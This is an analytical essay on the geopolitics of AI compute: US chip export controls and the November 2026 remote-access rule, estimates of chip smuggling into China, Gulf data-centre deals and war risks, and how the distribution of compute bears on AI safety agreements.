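Aluminium from Iceland is interchangeable with aluminium from Bahrain, and bitcoin mined in Kazakhstan with bitcoin mined in Texas, but AI tokens are not. A Chinese energy researcher quoted by China Economic Net said that a kilowatt-hour has a settled value, while a token's value depends on the model that produced it. A country with cheap power and a weak model may have to sell its tokens for very little, and one that hosts a better model may have to leave most of the income to the model's developer.

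The three industries also commit to a location for different lengths of time. A smelter can run for fifty years, and if its power fails for more than a few hours, the metal solidifies in the pots and can ruin them, so the smelter and its electricity supplier depend on each other for decades. Miners can pack up their machines and leave within weeks, as they did in Kazakhstan. An AI data centre is in between, because the building and grid connection last for decades, but the owner has to buy new chips every few years and can install them in another country each time.

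Finally, the older industries could buy their equipment and materials freely, whereas a country may need the United States' permission to buy advanced AI chips. Kazakhstan could import bitcoin machines without a foreign government's permission, and Iceland could order alumina from several continents.

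## What export controls on AI chips have done

American export controls have made advanced AI chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but they have not cut off its supply. Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage with smuggled chips, chips rented in other countries and weaker domestic ones. Advanced chips should be among the easiest productive inputs for the United States to deny another country, because so few companies make them or the machines used to produce them.

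### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing office, issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market that stayed under the limits because the links between them were slower. BIS changed the limits in October 2023 to cover those chips too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has fast memory but does less than a sixth as many calculations per second as an H100.

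In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry. By then the United States was withholding both the chips and the means of making them.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. It also introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and most of the rule was due to apply from May, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). Companies and partner governments protested. That May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison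 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

US policy on selling weaker Nvidia chips to China changed several times. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20, of which China had already imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the same chip. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that in December the United States agreed to sales of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

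In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive, and buyers must screen out prohibited remote users. By March, Nvidia was starting to make H200s for Chinese customers, according to Gerut's *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (2026).

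### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually still rent one abroad, receiving the results without taking possession of the chip. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

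The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed this route. BIS announced the interim final rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Its first part requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, wherever it is, if the sender knows the site will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of these places, so renting through a Singapore subsidiary doesn't avoid the requirement. BIS will review applications case by case.

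The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. At 1.1 kilowatts each, they would draw less than a megawatt, under a thousandth of the power of the New Carlisle site in Indiana. According to Morrison Foerster, sites that share their workloads count as one, and the requirement also applies if an operator later switches existing chips to Chinese customers.

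Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works because operators will soon need new chips. Recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt.

The second part requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers chips likely to be diverted. Chips for American companies are exempt as long as the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company cannot. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A third part gives fabs and packaging plants fewer ways to show that an advanced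 chip designed in one of the restricted countries is not meant for AI.

The rule covers data centres anywhere that serve companies from arms-embargoed nations, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, summarised it as restricting sales to data centres in those nations. The licence requirement applies to exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chips. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), from the news site AIAIAI.FYI, describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export. A separate bill before Congress, known as RASA, would redefine "exports" to include remote access, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

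Nanos, Patel and Sherman of SemiAnalysis point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, without the chips leaving the country.

Outside the United States, the rule extends export controls to computing sold as a service. When a customer in Shenzhen uses a data centre in Malaysia, no chip crosses a border. But the data centre needs chips to provide the service, so Washington can control the sale by deciding who may use them. The host country and the company that owns the chips do not have the final say.

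### Chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. It combines two calculations, one based on suppliers and one on the Chinese market. For the first, Epoch AI took allegations in indictments and news reports covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, reduced that figure to allow for false claims, and then scaled it up for undetected cases. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold.

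| Calculation | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from suppliers | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges are wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI assumes investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of it, a range based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the allegations have also not been proven in court. In the largest case, prosecutors allege that people at the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of servers, and BISI reports that a co-founder was arrested in March 2026. The investigative non-profit C4ADS (2026) examined only six months of government records and believes its findings almost certainly understate the volume of smuggling.

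Nanos and colleagues give a higher figure, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each. Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in server exports to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so servers that travel through a third country appear only in China's figure. Some of these are ordinary servers, which are legal. But servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs.

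They find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026. If each server cost $400,000 and held eight of Nvidia's newer chips, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that would be 550,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for the previous years gives about 1.2 million, which is reasonably close to the 1.4 million. The agreement is some evidence for the estimates because Epoch AI relied here on indictments and journalism rather than customs records.

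Neither figure includes rented computing. The Institute for Progress estimates that computing rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could have reached 32% by 2027 (cited in Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). About two-thirds of the overseas rental demand goes to Southeast Asia, so losing all of it would cut China's computing by about 15%.

### What the shortage costs Chinese developers

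Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. If hardware accounts for $1.80 of a $2 GPU-hour, the markup adds between $0.90 and $1.80, far more than a developer could save with China's cheap power.

Legal chips were expensive too. China imported $18 billion of H20s, which provided about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, at a price of around $82,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's records of smuggling cases imply that the manufacturer's price for an H100 was about $25,000, so Chinese companies paid about three times as much for the same raw computing power. This comparison understates the H20's usefulness for inference, which benefits from its fast memory.

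ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 million to 4.8 million), including smuggled and rented chips. That is about 14% of a world total of 20 million. Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that this share had been falling. The two estimates use different methods, but together they suggest that Chinese companies legally own less than half of the computing power they use.

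Chinese models lag American ones by less than the gap in computing would suggest. If the computing used for the best models grows fourfold each year, a rival with a fifth as much would reach any given level about 14 months later. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes the same five-to-one ratio but forecasts a Chinese lag of only three to six months, because American computing is divided among many companies while, in its scenario, China starts to pool its chips in a single project. China's best open models are currently only some months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers also use more efficient designs that need less computing, and they can learn from published research.

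The chip shortage may do more to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, paused new subscriptions as it neared its server limit, according to *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low Chinese prices explain part of that difference, so it doesn't directly measure lost sales.

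### First effects of the rental rule

By early December 2026 the November rule had disrupted the data-centre business in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese links, through its owners or tenants. The share could reach 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

Within ten days of the announcement, rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen and Asian data centres were looking for American customers, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). This suggests that Chinese demand had been holding prices up. Nanos and colleagues recount that Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for affected projects.

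AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the rule. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, that would pay for about 600,000 H100s for a year, or 200,000 for three years. Some of the delayed business may still go ahead, so the final loss could be much smaller.

Much of the cost of the controls falls on countries they do not target. According to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and investors and lenders are now reassessing the risks. Garcia Herrero reports that Southeast Asian banks have provided 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for the region's data centres since 2023, more than European or Chinese banks. If American cloud companies take over the space that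 Chinese tenants leave, the region could keep its data centres while American ownership rises.

SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them abroad. Inference is easier than training to divide among small sites, and the rule allows a few hundred chips without a licence, although BIS will count the chips at linked sites together. Developers would still need enough chips in China for training, where the shortage is greatest.

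BIS could also soften the rule. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and hasn't shown how freely it will grant licences. China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), and China's control of important minerals makes the threat credible.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

Critics argue that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that can't rely on Nvidia have to buy domestic chips, and Huawei can use the revenue and experience to improve. Domestic chips made up 41% of the AI-server chips shipped in China in 2025, according to the data company WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. In the first half of 2026, the five largest Chinese designers alone accounted for 47%, according to IDC. Creative Strategies expects China to accept weaker chips and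 higher power use, which its electricity surplus allows, in return for control over its chip supply.

Chip counts overstate this progress. Garcia Herrero puts Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 about 55% to 75% below an H100. Chinese developers have also been slow to train models on them. WireScreen counts 22 notable models that companies had built entirely in China by 2025, and only two of them were trained on Chinese chips.

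IFP, which supports the controls, argues that selling more American chips would not slow Huawei down. It says Huawei already can't meet demand because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its output, and that the Chinese government would protect its market anyway. Beijing restricted H20 imports as soon as Washington allowed them, which supports the second point. But Beijing may have acted because the April ban had shown how easily Washington could cut off the supply. If so, the American controls contributed to the policy that now favours Huawei.

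Export controls on Nvidia's chips raise demand for Huawei's, but controls on chipmaking equipment and memory keep Huawei from supplying many more. In the short run, the extra demand mostly raises prices and lengthens waits. The argument that controls build up a rival is stronger over ten years, because the same money and demand can also support Chinese companies developing their own memory and lithography machines.

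The loss of trust is harder to measure. Partner governments objected when the diffusion rule subjected their purchases to American licensing, and the new rule does so again for five countries, including Thailand, a treaty ally. A Malaysian or Brazilian buyer now has a reason to weigh the loss of sovereignty against buying American chips. So far such buyers have little alternative, since Huawei has few chips to export. Any loss of American sales would appear only once Chinese or other companies could sell comparable chips in quantity.

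### What would China have without the controls?

The effect of the controls on China's share of AI compute can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what China would have bought without them. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other countries affected by that autumn's rules had provided 20% to 25% of its recent data-centre sales. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, so if it would otherwise have kept receiving 20% to 25%, the controls have roughly halved its share. This comparison is crude, since some of the earlier sales were to customers stockpiling chips because they expected tighter rules, and Chinese demand might have grown more slowly than American demand anyway.

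BISI cites an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing capacity as China if it exported no chips there. Since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much as China. The two ratios may not cover the same years or the same chips, but the difference suggests that permitted sales and smuggling have left China with much more computing capacity than it would have had under a complete cut-off.

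The H20 ban is the closest to an experiment, because the United States imposed it and lifted it within four months. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China during that time, and grey-market demand seems to have fallen after the ban ended. Some banned chips evidently still reach China at a higher price, so counting blocked sales overstates how much computing power China lost. But Epoch AI could not tell whether grey-market sales recovered once China's own restrictions kept H20 imports from resuming.

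The effects of the controls are hard to separate from those of other changes. China has subsidised its chip industry since 2014, well before the first broad controls, and would presumably have continued without them. Chinese developers may have designed efficient models because chips were scarce, but developers everywhere want to save computing power.

Early assessments can also understate the effect of controls, because a country's stock of chips shrinks gradually. Suppose a country retires a third of its chips each year and buys just enough to replace them. If controls halve its purchases, its stock will be 17% smaller after one year, 28% smaller after two and eventually 50% smaller.

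## Who gains bargaining power: deals, dependence and war

The United States can refuse to sell a country AI chips, but many countries that want chips have money, electricity or minerals that Americans want. The deals of 2025 and 2026 have mostly favoured the United States, because a chip supplier is much harder to replace than a data-centre site. China has bargained more successfully than most countries because of its minerals, rather than its electricity surplus or its own chips.

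### Two theories of economic power

The economist Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* in 1945 to explain how Nazi Germany had gained influence over its smaller neighbours. In the late 1930s more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for only 1% or 2% of Germany's. Stopping the trade would have hurt both countries, but Germany could easily have managed without Bulgaria. Hirschman argued that a country's power over a trading partner depends on how much the partner gains from the trade and how hard it would be for the partner to find a substitute.

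*International Power* (2025) quantifies this idea for each pair of countries over 20 years. It compares how much each country depends on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods with a low trade elasticity, meaning that buyers don't readily switch suppliers when prices change. If the elasticity for furniture is four times that for chips, a dollar of chip imports counts four times as much as a dollar of furniture imports.

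In *Beyond asymmetry*, first published in 1978, Hirschman criticised his earlier book for ignoring how dependence creates forces that work against it. A small country thinks about its dependence all the time, while the large one has other things to worry about, so the small country may work harder to escape than the large one does to keep it dependent.

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that power comes from networks rather than from relations between pairs of countries. Networks of finance, communication and production tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the hubs that others already use. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect), if it also has suitable laws and agencies at home. They find that the United States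 and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

Buying from several partners is a remedy for Hirschman's kind of power, but it doesn't help much against a hub. A government could buy servers from Taiwan, cloud services from France and engineering from South Korea, and every machine could still contain an American-designed chip. The November 2026 rule on rented computing gives Washington both of Farrell and Newman's effects, since it requires licences for some buyers and reports on others.

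Individual cases are a weak test of either theory. They can show that a government used a form of leverage and that the other side responded, but the most successful threats may never become public because the target gives in early. Governments also bargain over several things at once. The Gulf deals involved arms, military bases and investment as well as chips, so nobody can say exactly which concessions were made in return for the chips.

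### What the UAE gave for its chips

President Trump and the Emirati president announced the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus was planned to reach five gigawatts, starting with one, under a new technology agreement between the two governments. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser.

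The UAE got access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

The UAE also has to find the power for the campus. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use up to a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. That is about what the UAE's four nuclear reactors produce.

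American companies will probably own or control most of the chips that the UAE imports. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary version of the deal would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 itself, subject to security and reporting conditions. The full 35,000 would use about 70 megawatts, assuming the two kilowatts per chip estimated for OpenAI's site in Abilene.

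The first phase of the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to cost $30 billion. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that G42 had completed two buildings with 200 megawatts of capacity by December 2026. That was about 19 months after the announcement and during a war, which lends some support to the UAE's reputation for building fast. But the completed buildings may not yet be full of running chips, and 200 megawatts is only 4% of the campus's planned capacity.

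Hirschman's test suggests that the United States had more bargaining power. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt site is worth 3.5% more in the UAE than in the United States, so an American company that lost access to the UAE and built at home would give up about $350 million of a $10 billion asset. If the UAE lost access to American chips, it would have almost no other supplier, because Huawei can't meet demand even in China. The UAE also lost some leverage by promising to cut ties with China, since the possibility that it would turn to Beijing was one reason for Washington to make an offer.

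Money may give the Gulf states more bargaining power than electricity does. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. Few investors can supply sums like that, whereas many places can eventually supply a gigawatt. But capital gives the most leverage before it is invested, because once an Emirati fund owns part of a data centre in Texas, the American government also has authority over that asset.

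### Saudi Arabia buys its own

Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, owns more of what it hosts. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund holds 51% of Humain and the oil company Saudi Aramco holds 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In November 2026, Humain signed agreements to borrow $667 million from a state infrastructure fund to buy GPUs and build substations and grid connections. It aims to have three gigawatts of capacity by 2030.

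The loans are small next to that goal. They are part of a programme of up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts, which would cost about $7.5 billion at Stargate UAE's $30 billion per gigawatt. The programme would cover roughly a sixth of that, and Humain would need other investors or customers to pay for the rest.

Some of those customers are foreign. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, is the first customer for a planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea coast. A Saudi company that owns chips and rents them to foreigners keeps the rental income as well as the payment for electricity, but it also bears the loss if rental prices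 fall.

Humain is still subject to American conditions even though it owns its chips. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for the company, on the same security and reporting terms as G42. Humain will need further approval whenever it wants more. Owning the chips changes how Saudi Arabia and its customers divide the income, but Washington keeps the same control over supply.

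### Iran strikes data centres in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, The Straits Times reports.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. The base can help defend the campus, but it also puts the campus beside a military target.

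Iran had no authority over any hub in the chip industry, and the UAE did not depend on Iran for computing. The theories of Hirschman and of Farrell and Newman therefore both imply that Iran had little power over an Emirati data centre. It could still do damage, because a data centre is a large building that can't move, and the warehouse-sized halls that make AI computing efficient also put billions of dollars of chips in one place.

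The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover, according to an estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Many commercial policies exclude war damage, so owners must buy this cover separately or bear the risk themselves. The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, where building materials arrive, and made it harder to attract engineers.

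Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their cost model to estimate what this would do to a 100-megawatt site in the UAE.

| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to construction | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in costs other than IT equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Site's value compared with the United States | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

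A short war therefore removes about five percentage points of value, or around $500 million, and a long one about eleven points, or $1.1 billion. In the long-war scenario, the UAE falls from first to sixth of the ten countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that these are illustrations based on very little data, and the insurance assumption looks low. The wartime quote was 5% of the sum insured. On a $3 billion site, paying 5% a year instead of 1% would cost another $120 million annually, or about $1 billion before tax over 12 years at the model's 6% discount rate. Insurers are unlikely to charge the wartime price for that long, but a company deciding where to build in 2026 couldn't be sure of that.

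Officials have been revising the design of the campus. Four people told Reuters that the single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The government is considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 says work is going ahead as planned. Splitting the campus would limit what one missile could destroy, but each site would need its own substation, cooling and guards, so the country would lose some economies of scale that made a five-gigawatt campus attractive.

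Investors haven't left the Gulf. الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in a Saudi business newspaper, reports that the Emirati and Saudi projects were continuing in September, and that Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from domestic and foreign investors. It also notes that the projects rely heavily on foreign partners such as OpenAI. Those partners can put later phases elsewhere without cancelling anything, so the effect of the strikes may not be visible for years.

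The war has probably weakened the Gulf states' position in the next round of bargaining. They had presented themselves to foreign investors as safe places with abundant energy. Now they need American air defences to protect American chips, so Washington could withhold the defences as well as the chips.

### Chinese minerals and transformers

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and makes nearly all of the world's primary gallium, which is used in power electronics and some specialised chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, and began requiring licences for seven rare earths in April 2025. Some carmakers soon ran short of magnets, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

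China seems to have won concessions on chips by restricting mineral exports. In July 2025, when the United States let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a trade deal over magnets. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the sales, so the mineral restrictions may not have been decisive.

Events that autumn are stronger evidence. At the end of September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. In October China announced much wider mineral controls, some of which would have applied to goods made outside China with tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, each government suspended its new rule for a year. China's rule resembled the American controls on foreign products made with American technology. It worked for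 the reason Farrell and Newman give, that companies worldwide relied on a stage of production under one government's authority.

Mineral leverage is easier to escape than chip leverage, though, as Hirschman's later argument would predict. China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then invested in an Australian mine, recycled more and kept larger stocks, and over the following decade its dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60%. Minerals also stay useful in storage, whereas stockpiled AI chips would be out of date before an emergency came. The world produces less than 1,000 tonnes of primary gallium a year, so a government could store several years' supply in a warehouse.

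New refineries still take years to build, and until they open, China can slow production of equipment that data centres and chip factories need. Its threatened countermeasures against the November 2026 rule could show how much of this leverage remains.

Electrical transformers give China less leverage. Manufacturers build each large transformer to order, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that many critical parts come from China. If China stopped selling those parts, American data centres already running would be unaffected, but new ones might wait longer for transformers. On the Carnegie figures, a three-month delay costs $178 million per 100 megawatts. American data-centre capacity grew by ten gigawatts in 2025. If a shortage delayed that much new capacity by three months, and all of it were as profitable as Carnegie's example, the loss would be about $18 billion.

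That is an upper limit, because many data centres earn less than Carnegie's example and some would get their transformers elsewhere, since South Korea, Mexico and several European countries also make them. China could therefore cause delays and higher prices but would find it hard to stop construction. Chinese manufacturers would also lose the sales permanently if American utilities found other suppliers.

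### Does sovereign compute make a country sovereign?

To reduce their dependence on American cloud companies, many governments are buying "sovereign compute", meaning AI chips on their own soil and under some form of national control. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that such purchases leave them dependent on foreign chips and models. Richardson and colleagues found a reliance on American-designed GPUs, which supports his point about chips.

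Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI systems need frequent updates to remain competitive, so a model running in a national data centre falls behind unless its developer keeps supplying new versions. They add that countries can't stockpile AI capabilities. A foreign provider might also cut back its service without hostile intent, for example to serve other customers first when computing power is scarce.

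Leicht's argument is weaker for models than for chips, because a country that owns hardware can download an open model and run it without the developer's permission. A hospital system or tax office could use a slightly older open model for years, but frontier research or cyber defence would suffer much sooner from relying on one.

Owning chips gives a country more time to adjust if it is cut off. An American provider could stop serving a foreign ministry within minutes. If the ministry ran an open model on its own chips, the United States could refuse to sell it more, but the existing ones would keep working for several years. The country would still fall behind. If the world's computing power doubled every year and the country could add nothing, its share after three years would be an eighth of what it had been, even if no chip had failed.

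A government therefore has to decide which risk it wants to insure against. A modest stock of chips running open models would protect it fairly well against a brief dispute or a provider's price rise. To withstand a long embargo, it would need a domestic chip industry or a second foreign supplier, such as Huawei, which has few chips to export. A national data centre run by an American cloud company may not protect against either risk, because the operator might have to obey an American order to shut off the service.

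### Could compute hosts act like OPEC?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc hosting a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the power of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting states. They think even a single-digit percentage would probably let the hosts do real harm, if they could credibly take it offline. There is a precedent in the oil market, where Arab producers withdrew about 7% of the world's supply in late 1973 and the price had roughly quadrupled by January 1974.

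Few hosts have that much compute. The UAE's first 200 megawatts could run about 100,000 Blackwell chips. These are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the world total of 20 million. The full gigawatt would be about 6% of today's total, but it would be a smaller share by the time it opens. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% between them since 2022, so a bloc would need many members with different interests.

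An oil exporter can also profit from withholding oil. If it cuts sales by 10% and the price rises by 30%, its revenue goes up by 17% and the unsold oil is still in the ground. A country that switches off foreign-owned chips earns nothing from the higher price of computing, because the extra income goes to whoever owns chips elsewhere, mostly American companies. The idle chips also age. If their useful life is three years, a six-month shutdown wastes a sixth of it.

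However, when the chips are foreign-owned, the host would lose far less than their owner if it carried out the threat, because electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour costs less than 2% of what the computing sells for. By Hirschman's test, this favours the host, at least in a short dispute over a site that is already running. This argument applies less to the UAE because G42 has invested its own money in the campus.

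Foreigners once owned the Gulf's oil industry too, which complicates the contrast with oil. The Saudi government bought out the American owners of Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the obsolescing bargain. A foreign company can demand good terms before it invests, but afterwards it can't take the mine or the wells away, so the host government can ask for more.

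Data centres only partly fit Vernon's pattern, because the owner can put each new generation of chips in another country. Saudi Arabia could count on decades of production from Aramco's wells. If chips have an economic life of three years, a government that seized a data centre full of new ones would have an asset worth a third of its original value after two years. The operator could also delete its models remotely and stop supplying software. The government could still run open models, but it would struggle to get more American chips, and other investors would become warier.

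Taxes and inspections are more useful to a host government, because it can demand them without driving the owner away. It can also require local partners, ask who is using the chips, or send officials into the building. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that this is easier with a company that has already invested in the country than with one that serves it from abroad. Competition from other countries limits how much the host can demand. If a new 100-megawatt site in the UAE were worth $350 million more to its owner than an American one, an extra tax costing more than that would lead the owner to build in Texas instead. The government could take more from a site that was already built, until its chips were due for replacement.

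The United States comes closest to holding the position in compute that large exporters hold in oil. It hosts most of the world's AI compute, its companies own much of the rest, and its government decides who may buy replacement chips. It can reduce other countries' supply while its own companies keep selling. Most other host countries have less leverage, because they mainly provide sites for data centers that foreign companies own.

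## What the distribution of chips and power means for AI safety agreements

The United States and China host more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between their two governments could cover most of the machines that train and run advanced AI. It might cap the size of training runs, require safety tests before release, or limit the use of AI to design its successors. Inspectors can also check chips and power stations more easily than software. The harder problem is convincing each government that the other will keep the agreement after the balance of chips and electricity has changed.

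### How many governments would have to agree

The United States and China together host 82% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's newer count, or 89% by the older count that Phillips-Robins and colleagues use. By comparison, they emit about 45% of the world's fossil-fuel carbon dioxide.

The US government can also give orders to American companies abroad. If those companies' share of the compute outside the two countries matches their 48% share of foreign data-centre investment in Richardson and colleagues' data, this adds roughly another 9% of the world's compute to what the US government can control.

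| Parties and reach of the agreement | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|
| United States, on its own soil | 72% |
| United States and China, on their own soil | 82% |
| Both, plus American-run sites in other countries | about 91% |

The last figure is only a rough guide, and even 91% might not be enough, since the danger of a training run depends on its absolute size rather than its share of world compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts to apply at 10^26 FLOP. An H100 in a well-run cluster does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a country with 1% of the world's compute, or about 200,000 H100s, could complete a run of that size in about two weeks.

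One determined country outside the agreement could therefore undermine it, unless that country ran short of chips. A different small group of governments has authority over chip supply: Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States. If they blocked sales to the holdout, it would keep its existing chips but fall behind as those chips aged.

### Counting chips and checking what they do

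In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons. Large data centres are detectable. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, because chips are physical products and are much harder to copy than algorithms or datasets. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies make the chips.

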